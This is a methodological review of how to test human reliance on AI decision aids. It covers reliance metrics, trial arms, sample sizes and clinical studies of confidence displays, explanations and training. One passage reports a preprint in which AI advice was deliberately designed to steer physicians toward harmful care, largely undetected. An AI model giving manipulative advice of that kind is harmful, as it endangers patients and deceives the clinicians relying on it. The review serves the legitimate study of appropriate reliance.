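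Testers also need the person-alone arm to interpret agreement with wrong advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses on screen in some consultations, while in the others it ran but its suggestions were hidden. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Most of the apparent over-reliance would therefore have happened without the assistant. The remaining 17 percentage points may be due to its advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

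A comparison arm without the AI is also useful when people answer twice, because they may improve simply by looking again. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after consulting a tool. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with certified AI software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary search tools. Without the search arm, the 11-percentage-point gain would have seemed to come from the software. Physicians did work faster with the software, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 seconds with the search tools.

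*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has this weakness. Its 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases, saw a language model's output and diagnosed the same cases again that day. They could not consult books or websites in between, but they could still have improved just by considering each case a second time. The easiest remedy is to ask people in the person-alone arm to reconsider each answer once.

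If testers suspect that people react to the label "AI" rather than to the advice, they can vary the label. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-ray advice written by human experts and labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

Each added arm requires more participants, so testers with a small budget have to choose which arms to run. A hospital deciding whether to buy an aid needs the person-alone arm, but a developer deciding between two displays can omit it if participants give an answer before seeing the aid's advice.

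### A first answer, or advice at once

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw the advice. In four, people saw the advice at once; some experiments used both methods. RAIR and RSR require a first answer, but asking for one may change the behaviour that the trial is meant to measure. Someone who has already answered may have thought harder about the case, or may be reluctant to change their answer.

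The published evidence does not settle which effect is stronger, because Guo and colleagues got conflicting results when they reanalysed the re-arrest predictions in two ways. The safest choice is to show participants the AI's output at the same point as in their normal work. A radiologist who normally writes a provisional report before opening the AI's output can do the same in the trial. If the AI's marks normally appear with the image, requiring an answer before showing them tests a way of working that the hospital doesn't use.

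Testers can still estimate RAIR and RSR when the advice appears from the start, as long as a randomly chosen group handles the same cases without it. In the example, clinicians working without the advice are right in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 72.5% of the cases where it is right. With the advice, they are right in 36% and 91.75% of those cases, respectively.

RSR ≈ accuracy with wrong advice / unaided accuracy on those cases = 36 / 60 = 60%

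RAIR ≈ (accuracy with right advice − unaided accuracy) / (100 − unaided accuracy) = (91.75 − 72.5) / 27.5 = 70%

Both results match the direct calculation because nobody in the example switches to a correct answer after wrong advice, or to a wrong answer after correct advice. Real people occasionally do both, so the results are approximate in a real trial. They also describe only the group, so we can't tell from them whether a particular clinician gave up a correct answer.

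A more thorough solution is to split the AI arm in two, with half the participants answering before they see the advice and half seeing it immediately. If the two groups' final answers are about equally accurate, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong, asking for a first answer probably made little difference, and testers can use the RAIR and RSR from the group that answered first.

### Choosing participants

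Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly members of the public or paid online workers. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, and it would be hard to recruit that many intensive-care doctors. Half of the papers acknowledged that using laypeople, or tasks unrelated to their expertise or stakes, was a limitation.

Novices and professionals should not rely on an aid to the same extent. In the example, the clinicians are right in two-thirds of the disagreements where the AI's confidence is low, so they should keep their own answers in those cases. People who have never read an X-ray might be right in only a third of them, so they should follow the AI instead. A display that persuaded both groups to follow low-confidence advice would make the novices more accurate but the clinicians less accurate.

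The benefit of an aid also varies with the user's expertise. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Some experience may not protect users from wrong advice. In the mammography study that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, moderately experienced radiologists chose the right grade only 24.8% of the time when the advice was wrong, little better than inexperienced ones.

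Trials with novices can still show whether people notice a warning, understand a percentage or can work the software, and they can rule out a display that confuses everyone. But effect sizes and the values of RAIR and RSR do not carry over to professionals. A sensible plan is to test several designs on novices and take the best one or two to a trial with professionals.

Those professionals should have the same mix of experience as the future users, and testers should randomise junior and senior staff separately so that the arms have similar numbers of each. Even then, the trial may have too few people to compare the two groups. The orthopaedic study found no significant difference in benefit between intermediate and senior physicians (P = 0.10), but according to the paper, 42 participants may have been too few to detect one.

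Cusacovich and colleagues accepted at most one doctor per clinic to make participants less likely to discuss the cases with each other. A hospital testing its own staff cannot do this.

### Incentives, case order and feedback

People weigh the effort of checking advice against the value of being right. Raees and Papangelis contrast sending one's boss an unprofessional email, which most people would want to avoid, with misjudging the mood of a tweet, which hardly matters. An online worker paid a flat fee per case earns the most per hour by accepting every recommendation, which would look like over-reliance but would mainly reflect how the worker is paid.

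A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to check the AI's answer, but if it covers only the final answer, they have little reason to try hard on the first. Someone who guesses and then adopts the AI's answer will have a high RAIR without having judged anything. Testers can avoid this by paying for either the first or the final answer, chosen at random after each case.

The bonus should also reflect how harmful each type of error is at work. If a missed fracture is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right reliance level in the example is 50%. Paying the same for every correct answer raises that level to 64.7% in the trial, so participants who respond sensibly to the payments would rely on the AI more than they should at work.

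Money is less likely to motivate professionals, and the family doctors in the Spanish study took part without pay. But doctors who volunteer for twenty unpaid consultations with an AI assistant are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and may trust it more to begin with.

The software should shuffle the cases separately for each participant, so that tiredness does not always affect the same ones. Testers must also choose whether to randomise people or cases. Cusacovich and colleagues turned the assistant on or off from one case to the next, so that every doctor worked both with and without it. Randomising cases requires fewer participants, because testers can compare each doctor's decisions with and without the assistant. It is unsuitable for testing a training session, because participants cannot forget the training before the next case. Even a warning label may leave people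 more careful after it disappears. Testers should assign each person to a single arm if the intervention may have a lasting effect.

Trial designers also have to decide whether to reveal the right answer after each case. A radiologist may hear a biopsy result weeks later or never, so immediate feedback would give her practice that her job doesn't provide. Withholding feedback would be just as unrealistic for a job where the outcome is obvious within seconds. Feedback also doesn't guarantee better-calibrated trust, because people may fail to learn from the outcomes they see.

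### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an intervention raises RSR from 60% to 70%. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows for a change in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The standard formula for the number of cases in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

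The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Only cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong count towards the 353. These make up 12% of decisions in the example, so each arm needs about 2,940 decisions (353 / 0.12), or 147 people making 20 decisions each.

This would be enough if every decision were independent, but some people are more stubborn than others, so one person's answers tend to be alike. Statisticians express this with a correlation, which is 0 if knowing one of a person's answers tells you nothing about the others. The required sample grows by the factor:

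1 + (relevant cases per person − 1) × correlation

With 2.4 relevant cases per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.28, and each arm needs about 190 people. That is slightly too few, because the formula assumes everyone has the same number of relevant cases. If the number varies by chance, some people will have five or six and about one in thirteen will have none. The factor then rises to about 1.46, and each arm needs about 215 people.

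Under the simpler formula, doubling the number of decisions each person makes, from 20 to 40, would cut the number of people needed by only a third, to about 130 per arm.

The aid's error rate has a much larger effect. If the hospital tested a very accurate product at its natural error rate, relevant cases might be only 1% of decisions. Each arm would then need about 35,300 decisions, or 1,765 people making 20 each, unless testers seeded errors.

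Using final accuracy as the main outcome would also require a far larger trial. The rise in RSR from 60% to 70% changes only 12 decisions in 1,000, so accuracy rises from 80.6% to 81.8%. Detecting that difference takes about 16,600 decisions per arm, even if they are all independent.

A trial large enough to detect the change in RSR may be too small to show whether the intervention is worthwhile. The clinicians gain those 12 decisions by rejecting more wrong advice, but would lose them if their RAIR fell by 5.5 points. With 190 people per arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference in RAIR is about 6 points. The hospital could therefore find a clear improvement in RSR but still be unable to rule out that overall accuracy had stayed the same. If it needs to be sure of a net benefit, it has to plan a larger trial from the start.

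### Fixing the analysis in advance

A preregistered trial has a public, dated plan that states the main outcome, the sample size, the reasons for excluding participants and the statistical test. Researchers who choose these after seeing the data can try several analyses and report the most favourable one. For reliance metrics, the plan also has to give the denominators, since the same clinicians have an over-reliance rate of 64%, 40% or 14.1% depending on the definition.

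The choice of outcome can determine whether a study finds a significant difference. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the main outcome was whether at least one was right. By that measure, accuracy was 62.3% without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a significant difference. When only the first diagnosis counted, accuracy was 47.8% without the assistant and 57% with it, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.08).

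The researchers chose the three-diagnosis measure because these consultations ended before any advanced tests, and a doctor with the right disease on her list can test for it. The choice is reasonable, but a doctor can add the AI's suggestion to her list without deciding whether she believes it, so the measure is a poor test of whether she can judge the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* has a similar problem. For the arm that received lists of possible diagnoses, it reports whether the right diagnosis was among the top five, and notes that only 65% of first choices were right.

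That paper also used one-sided tests for some comparisons. A one-sided test detects a change in only one direction, so it reaches significance more easily if the result goes the expected way. It is a bad choice for testing an intervention against over-reliance, because the intervention may easily make decisions worse.

The analysis should allow for repeated decisions by the same person and for some cases being harder than others. A mixed model does both. For RSR, it takes this form:

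log-odds of keeping a right answer = a + b × intervention + person effect + case effect

Here b is the effect of the intervention, which is coded as 1 for people who received it and 0 for everyone else. The person effect accounts for some clinicians holding to their answers more firmly than others, and the case effect accounts for some errors being more convincing. The Spanish study used this kind of model for diagnostic accuracy. The researchers also repeated the analysis 13 times, leaving out one doctor each time, to check that no single doctor was responsible for the result.

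The number of different errors in a trial limits how precisely it can estimate an effect, however many people take part. Suppose the benefit of a warning varies from one error to another with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 3 errors, this variation alone gives the estimated average benefit a standard error of about 9 points (15/√3), compared with about 3 points with 30 errors. Showing each participant a few errors from a pool of 30 is therefore better than showing everyone the same three.

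RSR and RAIR also depend on people's first answers. If an intervention makes people work harder before they see the advice, more of their first answers will be right, including on difficult cases where they are less sure. RSR may then fall even though their decisions have improved. Testers should compare the accuracy of first answers between arms before they compare reliance.

### Trials in which professionals received wrong advice

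*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included evaluating the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians, while the other half had recommendations with no errors.

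Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored each answer on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

The effect on people who used the advice was probably larger. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If all the harm occurred on the three cases with errors, and only among participants who consulted the model, they lost about 40 points on those cases (14.0 × 2 / 0.7). Making the advice optional is realistic, but testers who do so should report results both for everyone in the arm and for those who opened the advice.

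The trial's design does not support its conclusion that automation bias caused the whole difference. Both groups received advice, which was flawed for one group and perfect for the other. Physicians with no AI at all might also have scored well below 84.9%, in which case part of the difference would come from correct advice that the group given flawed advice did not get. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians without a model had a median score of 74% on similar criteria. They diagnosed different cases, so this result can't settle the question, but a person-alone arm would have helped to answer it.

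The reported confidence interval, 5.7 points either way, also warrants some caution. The published standard deviations would give a margin of about 6 points if all 264 diagnoses were independent. Similarity between one physician's answers usually widens the interval, though adjusting for the difficulty of each case can narrow it. The result is unlikely to be pure chance, but its exact size is uncertain with 22 physicians per group and three errors.

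*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's protocol and statistical plan, is dated 28 May 2025, about three weeks before the first participants took part.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison that the Pakistani trial lacked, though its participants were 111 novice medical students. Some students received correct AI explanations, some misleading ones and some none. Misleading explanations reduced accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. It would be risky to assume the same results for physicians, who have more knowledge to check an explanation against.

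*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested an intervention with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

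Everyone received the same mixture of right and wrong advice, so the trial cleanly compares the AI with and without an intervention. It provides good evidence that the two cues together improved the physicians' answers, but it is less clear that they improved the physicians' judgement of the advice. A red light based on three other models adds information about the case, so a physician who simply obeyed it would do better without learning to recognise an error. Separate arms with only the benchmark figure and only the traffic light would have shown which cue mattered.

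The overall score also combines the three cases with errors and the three without, so it can't show whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. The trial was too small to measure RSR precisely anyway. If 36 physicians per group each saw three wrong recommendations, and were initially right in 60% of those cases, each group would have about 65 relevant decisions. That is enough to detect a rise in RSR of more than 20 points, but not a rise of 10.

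A registry entry for the trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences lists 50 participants, but the final number was 72. Recruiting more people than planned is harmless if the researchers decided on it without looking at the results. If they continued because an early result was not quite significant, a P value of 0.016 overstates the evidence. Anyone judging a trial should look for an explanation of such a change.

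Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* summarises a 2026 preprint on medRxiv, a server for medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the AI's advice was designed to steer them towards one, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned with good care. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation.

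The gap of 47 points again combines harm from bad advice with protection from good advice. Physicians without any advice would presumably have made some harmful decisions, perhaps more than 2%. Because someone designed this advice to cause harm, the 49.4% figure is more relevant to a hospital worried about tampering, and it does not estimate how often doctors would follow an ordinary product's mistakes. Hardly anyone noticed the manipulation, yet about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, so physicians can avoid a bad recommendation without suspecting that anything is wrong with the system.

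In the Spanish study, by contrast, the wrong advice came from the assistant's own mistakes. This makes the result more relevant to a real product, but there were too few wrong suggestions for a firm conclusion. Doctors' odds of giving the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant were about twice as high when they could see its suggestion (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). That range includes both a slight reduction in the odds and a fivefold increase, so the non-significant result is not evidence that the assistant is safe. At least one author was also affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer, Medsys AI. The researchers partly offset this by using adjudicators who did not know which consultations had AI help, and by publishing the data and code so that others can check the analysis.

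## Correcting misplaced trust with displays, feedback and training

A correction can make people better at telling good advice from bad, or it can only change how much advice they accept. The trial by Qazi and colleagues could not show which had happened.

Reading RAIR and RSR together helps testers separate the two effects. In the invented example below, three hospitals each try a different correction with clinicians who start out like those who made the 1,000 decisions.

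| Correction | RAIR | RSR | Sensitivity d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 0.78 | 80.6% |
| A pause before each final answer | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 78.0% |
| A notice praising the aid's accuracy | 85% | 40% | 0.78 | 81.5% |
| A confidence score for each case | 80% | 65% | 1.23 | 83.4% |

With the pause, clinicians reject more wrong advice, but they also reject so much correct advice that accuracy falls by 2.6 points. The notice raises accuracy only because the AI is right in most disagreements. It leaves d′ unchanged, which means the clinicians are no better at spotting bad advice.

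Only the confidence score improves both RAIR and RSR, which is the clearest sign that people have become better at telling good advice from bad. When one rises and the other falls, testers should calculate d′, because the sum of the two can mislead. For example, the notice lowers the sum from 130% to 125% without changing d′.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

The simplest display shows how often the aid is right overall. It can correct a user's wrong idea of the aid's general quality, but the figure is the same for every case. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared this display with two that vary from case to case. They recruited 272 US adults online to judge from survey data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the others had advice from a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

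| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

People who were shown the AI's overall accuracy followed its advice more often than those who saw only its answers, but they scored about the same. They had little to gain, because following the AI every time would have raised their score only from 78% to 80%. They had also done ten practice cases and been told after every decision whether they were right, so they probably learned little from the accuracy figure. Showing the figure might help more when users badly misjudge an aid.

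To show accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the income model would be right. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the display gave the share of each group that the model had classified correctly. A hospital could group past scans in the same way, for example by tissue density, but it would need broad groups. The tree in the experiment had 517 nodes, which makes 259 groups. With 2,000 past scans, each group would have about eight on average, too few for a useful percentage. The income model was right 90% of the time on its training data and 80% on new data, so the hospital should also use scans that its AI did not train on.

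Both case-by-case displays could mislead people. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's eight errors came with reassuringly high figures. People who saw either display followed these errors more often than people who saw only the AI's answer, and followed the errors with low figures less often. They therefore used the figures much as one would hope, but did so even when the figures were wrong.

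In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply what appears to be the same experiment to physicians. They report in the abstract that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while information about similar cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The results in Behzad and colleagues do not support the claim about confident errors. People who saw accuracy for similar cases followed these errors slightly less than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the similar-case group still followed them more than people who saw neither display. The confidence-score group also had a higher average score than the similar-case group.

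The improvement in accuracy is a little uncertain because the paper compares scores mainly with a group that had no AI, which the researchers recruited separately rather than by random assignment. The participants also judged incomes, so the recommendations for physicians still need a trial with physicians.

### Confidence for each case

A confidence score gives people a reason to trust some recommendations more than others. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the score is misleading. In the study, 184 people answered each of 20 logic puzzles, saw a scripted AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence label was appropriate on eight puzzles (high when it was right or low when it was wrong), reversed on seven, and medium on five.

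Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with appropriate labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The researchers also report odds for automation bias and for its opposite, rejecting correct advice. These odds convert approximately to RAIR and RSR:

| Confidence label | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 65% | 88% |
| Misleading | 14% | 68% |

With misleading labels, people switched to correct advice only 14% of the time but switched from correct answers to incorrect advice 32% of the time, which is worse than if they had switched at random.

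When labels were appropriate, most of people's apparently excellent ability to tell right advice from wrong came from the labels. When the AI's confidence was low, people accepted about 14% of right advice and 12% of wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. A low-confidence label made them less willing to accept advice, right or wrong, and whether this helped depended on the label being appropriate.

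The sizes of these effects are less certain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. No group went without labels, so the experiment can't show that even appropriate labels are better than none. Also, few products are more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. An overconfident AI may be right only 80% of the time when it claims 95%, yet still be more confident on the cases it gets right.

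On a four-point scale, participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87), but rated advice with appropriate confidence labels only slightly above advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09). Asking users whether they find a confidence display useful would therefore be a weak test of the display.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, got a result that seems to conflict with this. They showed 150 people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people said how likely they would be to approve loans, before and after seeing a prediction of repayment. Calibrating the model reduced the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 8.9 to 0.8 points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 points for loans. Yet people's decisions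 correlated no more closely with the calibrated predictions than with the original ones.

Fregosi and colleagues changed whether high confidence went with right answers, whereas Nizri and colleagues used a calibration method that adjusts the probabilities without reversing their order. A day that looked wetter than another before calibration never looked drier afterwards, so people who mainly compare one case with another would behave much the same with calibrated and uncalibrated probabilities. For these users, how well an aid's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones matters more than whether answers given with 80% confidence are right exactly 80% of the time. Exact values matter when the decision depends on a threshold, such as ordering a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 2%.

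Nizri and colleagues also tried correcting for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a model of decisions under risk, holds that people treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The correction shows a more extreme number so that people perceive the intended probability. The paper's approximate formula converts a calibrated 80% to a displayed value of about 94%.

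In both tasks, people's decisions correlated more closely with these numbers than with the calibrated ones, though people did not report more trust in the model. The correlation measures how closely people followed the predictions, and following them more closely helps only if people had been giving them too little weight. The correction also deliberately makes the aid overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that exaggerated confidence could make people more accurate, but their experiments did not follow the effect over time. Users who keep track would eventually notice that predictions marked 94% come true only 80% of the time.

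In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) also studied how to present an AI's uncertainty, using images of possible skin cancers. People's accuracy rose from 53% before the AI's advice to 67% after it. Accuracy rose on every image where the AI was right and fell on every image where the AI was wrong, which the researchers describe as over-reliance. This pattern shows that people could not reliably recognise wrong advice. It does not show that they relied on the AI too much overall, because the AI alone scored higher than 67%.

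### Uncertainty within a language model's answer

A long answer from a language model may contain one doubtful statement among many sound ones, and a single uncertainty score can't show which statement is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty displays help. They gave 192 laypeople eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on each word where the model's uncertainty was high.

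None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. The differences were not statistically significant.

The word shading made people agree with the model more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67%. Agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, which suggests a general increase in reliance. The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for this, but both show the same pattern. One reason may be that the shading shows the probability the model assigned to each word, rather than whether the statement is true. A model can split its probability between two synonyms and still assign a high probability to the wrong drug. Readers may also have assumed that a mostly unshaded answer was sound.

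Showing scores for reasoning steps did not change how often people agreed with the model, but they checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They searched about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right, while the group shown no uncertainty had no significant difference. The scores may have helped people choose what to check, but any benefit was too small to improve their accuracy measurably. Tests of such displays should log checking as well as answers, since users may treat the scores as a substitute for looking things up.

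### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help people judge the reasoning behind advice and reject poorly reasoned advice, but the results so far are disappointing. In the law-school experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not improve the teams' scores. Behzad and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which making a model easier to interpret did not reliably raise trust in it, but accuracy figures did. Fregosi and colleagues describe earlier studies in which explanations made wrong advice look reliable, and another study in which incoherent explanations led people to ignore correct advice.

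An explanation that selects the evidence best fitting an AI's prediction makes any prediction look reasonable and gives people little help in spotting a bad one. In an experiment on student dropout, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026, *Not All Trust is the Same*) showed some participants the three facts about a student that best fitted the AI's prediction. Wrong predictions therefore came with the strongest available evidence in their favour, just as right ones did.

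Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the aid's answer. If an aid marks a line on an X-ray as a fracture, a radiologist can look at the line and decide whether it is one. If the aid shows that bone density contributed 30% to its conclusion, she can't use that figure to check the conclusion. Before running a full trial, testers can show experts right and wrong recommendations with their explanations and ask which are wrong. If experts with plenty of time can't tell, busy users probably won't either.

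### Learning from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether people correct their own trust in an AI's advice once they see how it turns out. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

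| Experiment and AI label | Recovered with / without the drug | Share treated | Judged effectiveness | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, high sensitivity | 70% / 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, low sensitivity | 70% / 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, high sensitivity | 70% / 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, low sensitivity | 70% / 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients with the low label. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most patients with the high label and believed that it worked.

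This may be partly because the physicians' own choices affected what they saw. In the first experiment, they gave the drug more often to patients with the high label, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of patients with the high label recovered, compared with 48% of those with the low label. A physician who compared recoveries by label would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare only treated patients, who recovered at the same rate under both labels.

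This can't explain the second experiment, where 70% recovered whatever the physicians did. The physicians in that experiment may have seen too few untreated patients. On average, they left only six or seven of the 30 patients with the high label untreated, so they had few chances to see that these patients recovered just as often without the drug.

Some initial trust was reasonable, because nobody had told the physicians that the AI was experimental or might be wrong. The task also left out the patient histories that doctors normally use, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. Still, the experiments are good evidence that seeing a series of outcomes is not enough to correct trust in a wrong classification. A hospital could instead give its staff a summary that compares recovery rates among treated patients with each label. In the first experiment,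 this summary would have shown 70% for both labels, but the researchers did not test whether showing one would help.

People who are told whether the advice was right may react too strongly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game with 60 questions about invented facts. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. For one group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly, with 70% to 100% confidence.

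| | No confident errors | Five confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average bet | 7 cents | 5 cents |
| Correct judgements | 89% | 78% |
| Earnings per question afterwards | 5.2 cents | 4.0 cents |

Right answers given with unusually low confidence reduced earnings less, to 4.2 cents per question. One confident error did not significantly lower people's bets, but three did.

People who saw five confident errors largely recovered their ability to judge the answers but were still reluctant to act on their judgement. After question 40, 90% of their judgements were right, close to the 92% for people who saw none, but they still bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents. A hospital whose staff were in this position would gain little from teaching them to spot errors, and would do better to show them how reliable the aid had been since the errors.

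Some of this caution was sensible, since five errors in a row are good evidence that a confidence score can fail. But in the next 45 questions, every answer with a confidence above 55% was right, so people lost money by staying cautious. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people also lowered their bets on both kinds of question, though more on the kind with the errors. A cluster of early mistakes in one function of an aid could therefore make people use its other functions less, even if those work well.

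The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. Participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet may mean they doubted their own judgement or the confidence score. The game took about seven minutes, and the researchers suggest the effect might be weaker when people use a system only now and then.

### Training on chosen cases and on failures

Someone who uses a reliable aid may not see it fail for months, so training can include failures from the start. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who operated a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only seen it work. But the training did not eliminate insufficient checking, and people who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked little.

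This is better evidence about checking than about accepting wrong advice. The researchers could observe checking whenever the aid gave a diagnosis, but they could observe people following a false diagnosis only when the aid was wrong, and 24 people provide few such cases. More checking will reduce errors only if people can recognise a wrong diagnosis. The physicians in the Pakistani trial, for example, did worse with flawed advice even though they had taken a course on using language models. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

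Another approach is to teach people where a particular aid tends to be right or wrong. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested training that described these patterns as rules in ordinary language. On multiple-choice exam questions, people with the AI scored about 75% with or without the training, slightly above the AI alone. They relied on the AI in 40.6% of cases with the training and 40.0% without it. The researchers think the training added nothing because the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and because people could already see its explanations. Some of these expressed uncertainty, which can help people recognise when not to trust an answer.

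The task in such an experiment needs to leave room for training to improve performance. Another task from the same paper left more room, because people and the AI each scored about 79% alone, but people using the AI without training scored 77.2%.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested the effect of telling people how an AI behaves on particular groups of cases. In one task, overall accuracy rose, mainly because people relied on the AI more in the cases the descriptions didn't cover. Accuracy did not clearly improve on the cases they did cover. In another task, accuracy improved on both groups of cases. Learning where an aid fails may reassure people about the rest of its advice, which is useful if they had been relying on it too little.

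Testers should therefore report RAIR and RSR separately for the kinds of cases the training covered and for other kinds. For example, a hospital might teach radiologists that its aid misses wrist fractures. If RSR then rises for wrists and RAIR stays the same for ankles, the radiologists have learned what the hospital intended. If RAIR falls for ankles, the training has made them suspicious of the whole aid. To reduce this risk, the training can include cases where the aid is right and the radiologist is likely to disagree with it. Testers should also use new cases and, if possible, wait a few weeks after the training, because radiologists who have just seen ten missed wrist fractures will be looking for more.

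### First answers, pauses and questions

The last kind of correction makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Spillner and colleagues describe three versions suggested by Buçinca and colleagues: delaying the advice, letting people decide whether to see it, and requiring them to answer first. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, requiring a first answer reduced over-reliance more than explanations did and lowered reported trust. In another study, veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had to answer first, which may only mean that they relied on it less.

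Spillner and colleagues found the opposite when they had 300 people predict which students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. People who had to answer first accepted wrong advice more often than those who saw the advice immediately. Explanations raised reported trust only when people had answered first, so a result from one procedure may not apply to the other.

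One possible reason is that people whose first answer was wrong felt confirmed when the AI agreed with them, and this measure of over-reliance includes those cases. The AI also made only four errors, which were the same for everyone, so different errors might have given a different result. The experiment is a good reason to test a first-answer rule before adopting it, but it does not show that such rules usually backfire.

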